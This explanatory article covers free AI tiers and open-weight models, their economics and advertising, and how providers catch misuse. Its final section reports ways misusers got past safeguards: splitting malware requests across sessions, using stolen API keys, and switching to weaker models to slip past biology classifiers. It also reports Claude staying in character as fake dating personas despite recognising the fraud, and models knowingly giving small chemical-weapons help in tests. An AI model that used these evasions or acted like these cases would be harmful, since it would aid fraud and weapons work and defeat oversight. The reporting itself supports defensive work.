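# Free tiers and open-weight AI models: business models and safety

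## What free access and open weights are

AI companies offer their models for free in two ways. Some let anyone use a model on the company's own computers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others publish the model's files so that anyone can download and run it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. People call both "free", and some companies do both with the same model. The difference matters for safety because a company can stop misuse only where it can see the use and cut it off, which it can't do when people run their own copies.

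### Models, weights and computing

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as a paragraph of text. Engineers set up a large network of simple connected units and run a training procedure that adjusts the strength of each connection, example after example, until the outputs improve, rather than writing out the model's behaviour rule by rule. These strengths are numbers called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the weights as the crucial information that lets a model generate useful responses. Anyone who has the weights and the fairly small amount of code needed to run them has the model. Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights.

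Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model usable, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples such as a large set of radiological images, costs far less.

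Inference is the use of a model after training. Each question requires new computation, and "reasoning" models, which generate long intermediate steps before the final answer, require more per question than models that answer at once. A developer therefore pays one very large bill for training and then running costs that grow with use.

A chatbot includes more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Filters that catch dangerous requests or answers are often part of the surrounding system. A developer who publishes weights publishes the model, and whoever runs it decides whether to add filters.

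### Proprietary, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a proprietary (or closed) model keeps its weights. Others use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download.

"Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the result for any purpose. Developers may withhold data they cannot share if they describe it fully. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly stricter "fully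 open" category, which also requires the data to be available for download. They report continuing disagreement about which parts an open-source release must include. Lawmakers have also written their own definitions.

Most models that companies call open source do not meet this standard. Meta's Llama models came with a restrictive licence and without the training code. DeepSeek's R1 comes closer. DeepSeek (2025) announced it as "fully open-source" and released it under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence that allows commercial use. But according to OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a database that tracks how open AI releases are, DeepSeek has not documented the model's pre-training or post-training data, beyond claiming that it pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) in Chinese and English. Outsiders can run R1, alter it and sell services built on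 it, but they cannot rebuild it, so it is an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, conclude that "open source" often overstates how transparent such releases are. They also argue that the weights matter most for governance, because access to them is what allows someone to repurpose a model.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides access more finely, into six levels from fully closed to fully open. She worked at Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. Bengio and colleagues use seven levels, which start with models that no outsider can use and pass through apps, APIs and APIs that permit fine-tuning before reaching downloadable weights. The first edition of their review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares a fully closed model to a hedge fund's private trading algorithm and a model behind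 an API to a cloud service for building websites.

OpenAI tried several of these levels within four years. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, publishing a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, while the company and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse (OpenAI, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*). The full version, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*, 2019). OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse up to then. GPT-3, released in June 2020, was available only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for its research, very large models were too expensive for most outsiders to run anyway, and an API let the company respond to misuse. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30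 November 2022 (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). OpenAI (2022) described it as a free research preview meant to gather users' feedback. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, claimed performance on par with OpenAI's o1, and offered the model on its own chat site and through a paid API.

### Two meanings of "free"

A free tier lets people use a model on the company's servers without paying. The company pays the inference cost of every question and has to recover that money elsewhere. It can also set limits, switch models or close the service.

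Open weights are free to download, and the copy keeps working whatever the developer does afterwards. Running the model still costs money, either for machines and electricity or for a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them. When DeepSeek announced R1, it offered the weights as a free download and also sold access to the model on its own servers through an API, at $0.55 per million tokens of new input and $2.19 per million tokens of output.

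The table compares five forms of access.

| Form of access | Who sees the conversations | Who can block a user | Who can change the model | Who pays for the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free account with the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Paid account with the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The user, through a subscription |
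| API | The developer, and the business whose app sends the requests | The developer can cut off the business; the business can cut off its own users | The developer; some also let customers fine-tune a version on the developer's servers | The customer, by volume of text |
| Open-weight model run by a host | The host | The host, though the user can go to another one | The host, and anyone else for their own copy | The host at first, then usually the user through fees |
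| Open-weight model on one's own machines | Whoever runs it | Nobody outside | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |

Here, a provider "sees" a conversation if it holds the text on its servers and can examine it, mostly with automated tools. In its privacy policy, OpenAI (2026) reserves the right to use personal data to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse of its services, and to train its models on what users type unless they opt out.

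The difference between the top and the bottom of the table has already mattered in practice. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. This argument suits OpenAI's business, which sells hosted access, but it is correct that a developer has no logs of computation on someone else's machine.

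The same lack of logs protects honest users' privacy. According to Bengio and colleagues, one benefit of open weights is that people can keep sensitive data on their own devices without sending any to a third party. The developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install a fix, whereas the provider of a closed model can update it for every user at once. Anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting without asking permission, but they can also train it to stop refusing requests.

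A host takes over much of the control that the developer gave up by releasing the weights. It can read requests, filter them and close accounts, but it cannot keep a customer from using the model, because another host can offer the same weights.

### Three hard cases

A free tier normally requires an account, but ChatGPT has not required one since April 2024 in most of the countries it serves (the main exception is Europe outside the UK). OpenAI announced the change in *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) and said it would block prompts and answers in a wider range of categories for guests, who use ChatGPT without an account. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI*, a blog post on the announcement, that the company gave no details of what this meant. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, a guest can have only one conversation at a time and loses it when starting another.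 OpenAI trains on guests' chats by default. A guest can turn this off, but the setting applies to one browser and resets when the guest clears the cookies.

Guest use matches the free-account row of the table in every column except the one about blocking. OpenAI holds the text, controls the model and pays for the computing, but it has no account or other lasting identity to ban. It can refuse a request, and presumably it can block a browser or a network address for a while. OpenAI also blocks a wider range of content for guests, which looks like a substitute for account bans, since it knows less about these users and has to rely more on filtering the text.

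DeepSeek's own app works like ChatGPT's free tier. Although the model's weights are public, users' chats go to DeepSeek, just as ChatGPT users' chats go to OpenAI. The privacy policy of DeepSeek (2026) names a company registered in China, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, as the provider and controller of the app and the website. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an analysis from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that European users' data go directly to servers in China, with no European company in between. The policy in force when the app launched in Europe, dated 5 December 2024, did not mention where DeepSeek stores data; an update in February 2025 did. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data*, by the blogger cncsmonster, quotes terms that allow DeepSeek to use chats from the website and the app to improve its technology unless the user opts out.

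When the same weights run on another host's servers or a university's own machines, DeepSeek receives no data. "Open-weight" means only that the developer has released the files, and who can read a conversation depends on whose computer the model runs on.

Anyone can download Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but its 2.8 trillion parameters make it hard to run. In *Kimi K3*, the hardware rental company Vast.ai puts the weights at roughly 1.4 terabytes, about ninety times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run the model, but Vast.ai considers buying such a server too expensive for many teams and recommends renting. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post by a Hugging Face user, instead proposes an older two-processor server with a lot of ordinary memory and some help from a graphics chip. This relies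 on K3 being a "mixture of experts", a network divided into blocks of which only a few (here 16 out of 896) work on each token. The server would still need access to all 1.4 terabytes, and ordinary memory is much slower than the memory on specialised chips.

K3 still counts as open-weight because its weights are available, however much it costs to run. But a model's size affects how useful its weights are. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in mid-2025 and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. DeepSeek released R1 as a full model along with six small ones made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A hobbyist may be able to run the smallest models at home, but most people who want K3 will use it through a host, who can read their requests and close their accounts much as a proprietary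 provider could. A company, government or criminal group that can afford to rent eight chips can run K3 itself. The firm that owns the hardware can end the contract, but the customer controls the software, and Moonshot is not involved.

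## Why companies give free access to their leading models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT with no business model to cover the cost of serving free users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*, retells what Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg Businessweek. A few weeks after the launch, he told colleagues that the company couldn't go on like that and that he would consider any idea for paying for ChatGPT. OpenAI tested monthly prices of $20 and $42 and chose $20 without a formal pricing study. It opened the Plus subscription in February 2023 and kept the free version.

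Companies and commentators have offered several reasons for keeping a free version. It may turn users into subscribers, carry advertising, supply conversations for training, keep people away from rivals, or serve the company's mission of spreading the benefits of AI. Some of these reasons matter more than others, and some fit one company much better than another.

### What free users get

OpenAI has opened some of its flagship models to free users and kept others for subscribers. When it added GPT-4 to ChatGPT in March 2023, only subscribers could use it. In May 2024 it gave everyone GPT-4o, with a message limit that varied with demand, and switched free users who reached the limit to the older GPT-3.5. In January 2025 it was selling unlimited use of o1, then its newest model, through a Pro plan at $200 a month. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, free users got limited use of it and then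 a smaller version. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans as getting the model, but not the free plan.

OpenAI's newer products have also reached the expensive plans first. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes "dots", personal agents that run all the time, watch a user's connected email and calendar, and browse websites on their own cloud computer. OpenAI offered them to Pro and some business customers in September 2026, then to the $20 Plus plan on 2 December. It did not say whether people without a subscription would get them. Cost is a likely reason for starting with the expensive plans, since an agent that runs all day uses far more computing than a chat that runs only when someone sends a message.

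Anthropic also has a free version of Claude, and Meta builds its assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp at no charge. Google has a free plan too, but its premium plans offer more advanced models, higher usage limits and extra features, according to Tom's Guide's *Ever wonder why ChatGPT is free?*. The companies often change their usage limits, so any list of message counts soon goes out of date.

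People who use ChatGPT without an account get only a very limited set of features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*. They are also the cheapest users to serve.

### Winning future subscribers

The most common commercial argument is that some free users will later pay, and OpenAI's numbers are consistent with it. The user figures below come from *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 compiled OpenAI's announcements and press estimates. The shares are calculated from those figures.

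| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | Paying users | Paying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 300 million | About 15.5 million (press estimate) | About 5% |
| Mid-2025 | About 700 million | About 35 million (press estimate) | About 5% |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | Over 50 million consumers and over 9 million business users | About 6.6% |
| December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion | Over 100 million, consumers and businesses together | About 8% |

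Between February and December 2026, the number of people paying for ChatGPT rose by about 70% while weekly users rose by a third, as one would expect if people try it free and upgrade later. But the paying total also includes employees whose firms bought them seats and people who went straight to a paid plan, so it is not a count of those who pay because they first used ChatGPT free. Tom's Guide's figure of 0.3% for the share of users who pay is almost certainly wrong, because with close to a billion users it would mean about three million subscribers, and OpenAI had already announced over 50 million in February.

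Anthropic has made the same argument to investors. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, it called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who try Claude on their own go on to press for it at work. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the phrase and adds that Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free versions to investors in similar terms before they went public. A company can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence of its motives than a press release would be. But a prospectus is also meant to sell shares, and Anthropic doesn't say how many contracts began with a free user.

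Much of Anthropic's income probably has little to do with free users. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of its revenue. According to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*, customers who pay by usage brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Subscriptions brought in the remaining $3.2 billion or so.

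Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the prospectus that free access to Claude took at most $640 million of computing in those six months, up from at most $119 million a year earlier. Anthropic did not publish such a figure. That is at most about 4% of revenue, or a fifth of subscription revenue, compared with at most 10% of revenue a year earlier. Marketing and advertising costs rose by $273 million over the same period, according to the prospectus. On these numbers, free access resembles a moderately large marketing expense, and it would pay for itself if it led to even a small part of the company's growth.

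### What a free user can cost

OpenAI has not published what its free users cost, but one can work out the most they could cost before the free tier stopped covering itself. Let *s* be the share of users who pay, *P* what each of them pays in a year, *m* the margin left after the cost of serving them, and *a* the advertising income per free user. The free tier covers itself while a free user costs less per year than:

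(*s* × *P* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *s*) + *a*

Suppose 5 users in 100 pay $240 a year, the price of Plus, and OpenAI keeps half. That is $600 from the five. Advertising at a run rate of $1 billion, spread over 1.14 billion free users, adds about $0.88 for each of the other 95. The limit is then $7.19 a year per free user. The first row of the table below uses these assumptions, and the other rows change them.

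| Assumptions | Limit per free user per year |
|---|---|
| 5% pay $240, 50% margin, $1 billion in advertising | $7.19 |
| 8.3% pay $240 (the December 2026 share), otherwise the same | $11.82 |
| 8.3% pay $120 on average | $6.36 |
| 8.3% pay $240, 85% margin | $19.45 |
| 8.3% pay $240, 50% margin, $2.5 billion in advertising | $13.18 |
| 8.3% pay $240, no margin | $0.91 |

The 85% margin is Anthropic's for the first half of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier. It probably overstates the margin of a consumer business, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, while subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use. The zero margin in another row is also plausible. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 Pro plan because people used it much more than the company had expected. The row with an average payment of $120 accounts for subscribers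 on Go, a plan cheaper than Plus. It gives the same result as assuming that everyone pays $240 but only half of them subscribed because of the free tier.

These limits are also generous because they put the whole subscription margin toward free users and leave nothing for training. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the same half-year, more than twice what it spent serving paying customers.

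OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of how much free use $7.19 can buy. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. If an average message uses 1,500 input tokens, including the earlier conversation, and 400 output tokens, it costs about 0.08 cents at the new price. At that rate, $7.19 buys about 25 messages a day for a year, up from five before the cut. If a flagship model cost ten times as much as Luna, the same money would buy two or three a day. The calculation assumes that the price covers OpenAI's costs and that free users mostly get a model of about this size, neither of which OpenAI has confirmed. Still, it shows why a company would ration its best model and move people to a smaller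 one after a few messages, and how quickly falling costs can change how much it can afford to give away.

Guests cost even less to serve. The Information, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's engineers had cut the cost of answering guests by more than half, and that a few hundred Nvidia chips could now serve them all. The Decoder, which relayed the report, cautions that the saving may not carry over to the full product. Assuming 500 chips at $3 an hour each, guests would cost OpenAI about $13 million a year, far less than its advertising income.

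When computing is scarce, serving free users also costs a company the revenue it could have earned by using the same chips for paying customers. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing it has. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. At that rate, the computing that went to free users, which cost at most $640 million, would have brought in over $4 billion. That is an upper bound, because the $640 million is itself a ceiling and some buyers would not have paid that price. Still, the lost revenue is a reason to expect free access to shrink when paying demand rises, even at a company that spends little on free users.

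### Advertising

ChatGPT carried no adverts for its first three years. OpenAI began testing them in the United States early in 2026, on the Free and Go plans. The advertising business reached a run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). On 21 October OpenAI added 26 countries, bringing the total to 89. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by then, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and Enterprise still see no adverts.

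Advertisers like ChatGPT, as they like search engines, because people often use it when they are about to buy something. PYMNTS, which runs its own consumer surveys, found that ChatGPT's share of consumers' product research rose from 2% to 30% in two years. Someone who asks for help choosing a mattress tells the company more about what they want to buy than someone scrolling through photos.

Advertising is growing but so far pays for little of the free tier. Its run rate of $1 billion is about 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's finance chief gives for the whole company, and equals about 91 cents a year per free user. A Plus subscriber pays as much as about 260 free users bring in through adverts. The actual figure per free user is probably a little lower, because people on Go see adverts too. Fortune, repeated by PYMNTS, reports $2.5 billion in booked advertising revenue for 2026. That is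 hard to reconcile with a run rate that reached $1 billion only late in the summer, unless the bookings include campaigns that have yet to run. Even $2.5 billion would come to only $2.27 per free user. However, Google's advertising business took about four years to reach the same level, so the present figures may be a poor guide to what adverts will bring in by 2028.

*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the rules OpenAI has published for the adverts. OpenAI labels adverts, keeps them visually separate from the answers and promises that they do not influence those answers. It chooses them by the topic of the current conversation, the user's general location and the type of device. It needs the user's consent to base adverts on their wider activity in ChatGPT. Advertisers see total views and clicks, but not chats, chat history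 or personal details.

### Whether adverts change the answers

Critics worry that adverts might lead ChatGPT to favour companies that pay, and that OpenAI might design it to keep people talking, since longer conversations leave more room for adverts. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the adverts. According to The New Republic, she argued that the company risked repeating the social media model of optimising for engagement.

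The OpenAI rules that Pogorelec lists address favouritism, but none limits how OpenAI may use time spent in the app as a goal. A company can keep adverts out of every answer and still train its model, without any advertiser's involvement, to end each reply with a question or to flatter users so that they come back.

A company's incentive to encourage use depends on how it charges. Anthropic earns most of its money by metering, so its revenue rises when customers use Claude more. A flat subscription has the opposite effect, as Altman found with Pro, because each extra message costs the company money and brings in nothing. Advertising falls somewhere in between, depending on the rate. Assuming a free user sends three messages a day, advertising revenue of 91 cents a year comes to about 0.08 cents a message, roughly what a message costs at Luna's price. OpenAI would then gain almost nothing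 from a longer conversation. If adverts brought in $2.5 billion on the same number of messages, each message would earn about 0.2 cents, and longer conversations would become profitable. Hitzig's objection therefore gets stronger as the advertising business succeeds, and the absence of visible harm in the first year of advertising is weak evidence against it.

Outsiders could test the promise about answers by putting the same shopping questions many times to free accounts in countries with and without adverts, and counting how often ChatGPT recommends companies that advertise. Comparing free with paid accounts would be less useful, because the plans may run different models. Engagement would be harder to test. Testers would have to track changes in the length and tone of replies over months and separate them from the effects of ordinary model updates, and only OpenAI has the records to do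 this well. None of the published rules provides for an outside check of either.

Adverts may also become harder to separate from answers. In September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with a small group of US advertisers, and it has said it is looking for "more native ways" for businesses to deal with consumers inside ChatGPT. A conversation with a sponsored agent is itself an advert, whereas a labelled box beneath a reply is easy to tell apart from the reply.

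Anthropic has kept adverts out of Claude, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that it is not building an advertising network. The decision costs it little. Emarketer, a market research firm, forecasts a US reach of 5.4% for Claude, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. If Claude had 100 million free users, an illustrative guess, adverts at ChatGPT's rate would bring Anthropic about $90 million a year, less than one per cent of its revenue. Having no adverts also helps Anthropic sell to businesses that worry about bias. The decision still removes one source of pressure on Claude's answers, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it depended on a billion people who don't pay.

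### Conversations as training data

Gathering feedback is the oldest reason, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT for that purpose. Tom's Guide argues that free users have in effect worked as OpenAI's research department, because each question, follow-up and thumbs-down shows the company what works, and no team of testers could match the variety of questions that hundreds of millions of people ask.

Free users' conversations could plausibly help developers improve their models. A follow-up such as "no, I meant the other one", or a question that someone rephrases and asks again, marks a failure that a developer can correct in post-training. Free users are also likely to include more beginners and to write in more languages than paying professionals do. But additional conversations become less useful as their number grows, and over 100 million paying users already generate a great many, so free users'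 conversations would help much only if they added variety.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic suggests that a company can build a leading model without an enormous free audience. Emarketer's forecast gives OpenAI a US audience about seven times Claude's, but Digiday describes the leading models as close enough in ability that a company's reputation counts for a lot. If free conversations were a decisive advantage, OpenAI's models should be clearly better. The companies differ in many other ways, including money, staff and computing, so this rough comparison doesn't show that the conversations are worthless as training data. Anthropic also gets detailed feedback from paying programmers, whose code either runs or fails, and this may teach a model more than casual chat does.

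OpenAI asks people before it uses their wider activity to personalise adverts, but it trains on their chats unless they opt out. It has not explained the difference. Training by default gives it far more training data than asking at sign-up would, because most people never change the setting.

### Keeping users from rivals

People seldom change their search engine or email provider, and Tom's Guide argues that AI companies give their products away to become a similar habit. In April 2026, Semafor's *Why OpenAI’s slowdown isn’t as bad as it looks* went further, arguing that winning users mattered more to OpenAI than sales because a chatbot that connected a person's whole digital life could make OpenAI a rival to Apple and Google. At the time, OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion, and its sales growth seemed to be slowing sharply.

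ChatGPT has the widest reach. PYMNTS found that 80% of people who use AI tools have tried it, compared with 48% for Gemini and 30% for Microsoft's Copilot. But trying a product shows little loyalty when the alternatives are also free. OpenAI missed its goal of a billion users by early 2026 as competition slowed its growth, according to *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. A free tier seems necessary to compete, since rivals offer one too and some open-weight models cost users nothing, but it does not guarantee a lead. A company that withdrew its free version while rivals kept theirs would probably lose many of its free users within weeks.

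Free users stay mainly out of habit, since they lack most of the features that would make it hard to leave. A dot that has access to someone's calendar, signs in to their accounts and pays for their shopping would be hard to replace, but OpenAI sells dots only to subscribers. ChatGPT Wallet, which the agent uses to make purchases, is open only to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States.

Google and Meta have a different reason to offer free AI: they are defending existing businesses. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in early 2025 that he had almost never used Google since ChatGPT gained search. This is partly a competitor's boast, but if many people did the same, Google would lose the searches against which it sells adverts. A free Gemini can be worth its cost to Google, even if it earns nothing itself, as long as it keeps people using Google's products. The same applies to Meta, whose income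 depends on the time people spend in its apps.

Anthropic's results suggest that a company can earn well without a vast free audience. In the most recent quarter that Mediasat reports, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, though far more people use ChatGPT. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which are fewer in number but use the product heavily and pay for what they use. Semafor called this "a very different business model" in April, and it has earned more than OpenAI's since then.

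### The stated mission and the December 2026 memo

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most valuable work that humans do, benefits all of humanity. It says adverts serve that mission by helping to fund free and low-cost access around the world. This may be sincere, but it is hard to test while free access serves both the mission and the business, as it did when ChatGPT was growing fast. The two conflict when a free user costs money and is unlikely ever to bring any in.

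OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo on 3 December 2026 that revenue would replace weekly active users as the company's most important measure, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. If the same spending would attract more weekly users in one region and more expected revenue in another, he wrote, OpenAI should favour the second, all else being equal. OpenAI would also sometimes build for people "who can pay for a new capability before we can bring it to everyone". It would keep the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, and income from paying customers would help make new capabilities cheaper and more widely available.

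Brockman called the new measure "time-discounted revenue", meaning the income OpenAI expects in future, with later income counted for less. At an assumed discount rate of 20% a year, $240 for a year of Plus bought two years from now counts as about $167 today. A free user with a 5% chance of buying it then is worth about $8, and one with a 1% chance is worth under $2, though each counts as one weekly user. Brockman also told staff that most projects should look ahead about six months, because two years is an extremely long time in AI. This shorter horizon favours free users who are close to paying or who see adverts now, over a student who might subscribe after finding a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese report of Bloomberg's account of the memo, he called weekly users a "proxy" that needs a further step to become revenue. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg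 that OpenAI still plans to increase their number.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that the memo came as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public in 2027, after reports that its sales growth had stalled. Published figures for its revenue conflict. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, while OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a run rate of $50 billion for the end of that month. The Wall Street Journal reported that the run rate was still about the same at the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's internal goal. That implies a goal of about $62 billion, so OpenAI is unlikely to have already reached $70 billion unless Axios's sources were counting something different. Friar also gave a figure of $10 billion a quarter, which is easier to reconcile with her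 run rate because a quarter's total includes its earlier, weaker months. OpenAI replied that revenue from its business customers had doubled in the third quarter on an annualised basis and that advertising was growing fast.

The memo and the launch of Astra together suggest that OpenAI will keep a free chatbot but give it new capabilities later than before. Brockman defends this by saying that paying customers fund the development of cheaper models, and the 80% cut in Luna's price shows that costs can fall quickly. Whether free users benefit depends on how long the delay lasts, and the memo sets no limit. Money may not be the only reason for a delay, since a company can also hold back a model because it thinks wide access would be dangerous.

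## How a provider detects and stops misuse of a model it hosts

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and produces every answer, so it can check for misuse at several points. Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot for a program that steals the passwords saved in other people's web browsers. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, an automated filter may block the request or the answer. If the person keeps trying, the company's investigators may notice the pattern and can then close the account. The company can then change its filters to catch others who try the same thing.

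### Refusals and filters

A model trained to refuse harmful requests needs almost no extra computing to do so, because it writes the refusal in place of an answer. Refusals work best against openly criminal requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the plainly malicious requests. It did worse when the operator broke the work into small pieces and spread them over later sessions, because each piece looked like ordinary web development.

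A model can judge only the text it receives. A Chinese app company described in the same report ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone on them was human, but Claude played most of the people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. The company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the conversations that investigators sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

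Refusals can also weaken when a model operates a computer instead of chatting. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more vulnerable to misuse in some of these settings. In its tests, the models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons.

If a user does talk the chatbot into writing the password stealer, a classifier that reads the request, the answer or both may still stop it. Google lists classifiers among its protections for Gemini, along with safeguards inside the model and account closures. A company can build a separate classifier for each subject it worries about. Anthropic has classifiers for biology, hacking and attempts to copy its models by distillation, and recently added a set for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

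Classifiers require extra computing and block some harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users and raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, the company described a redesigned version that added about 1% to the computing and refused about 0.05% of harmless requests.

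Even if the classifier wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless requests, most of its flags are false when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are dangerous and the classifier catches nine of them. It would also flag about 500 harmless ones, so only one flag in 57 would be right. At the older rate of 0.38%, about one in 420 would be right. The company can loosen the classifier and miss more dangerous requests, or tighten it and annoy more people, but it can't safely ban everyone the classifier flags.

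It is hard to decide which biology requests to block. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on its stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that they provided mostly clerical help. But two projects that redesigned toxins went ahead almost unhindered. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, while these researchers were working on new compounds that could become either painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably determine a user's intent in such fields, and that it should offer its most capable biology models only to users it has vetted. It has already restricted a wide range of legitimate but risky biology on Claude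 Fable 5, so some scientists with good reasons to ask will be refused.

### Accounts, investigators and bans

Someone who splits the work on the password stealer across ten conversations may get past both the model and the classifier, but the company can still connect the conversations through the account. It can compare sign-up details, payment cards, network addresses and request speed, which takes little computing. *Cyber Operation* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords. In another case, OpenAI (2025) linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

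These signals fail when an attacker uses someone else's account. A business that uses a model through an API identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Thieves collect these keys from public code and hacked companies. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a criminal group that attacked other organisations for about three weeks with a key stolen from a victim, and a lone political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacker mixed the attack traffic with the key owner's normal traffic, all of it under the owner's name.

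Some customers also have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their text. This protects confidential business information, but investigators can't read the text later. One platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude used such a service to hide its users' requests.

Human investigators decide what the flags and account signals mean. They can read a suspect's stored conversations together, search public records and compare notes with other companies. Criminals often reveal evidence by using the chatbot for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers at a scam centre, apparently in Cambodia, who asked ChatGPT for help with daily reports on their victims. One gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes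 people running a Chinese influence campaign who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they avoided detection. Investigators' time is expensive, so they can look at only a small part of what the automated checks flag. Their work also means that employees read some users' private conversations.

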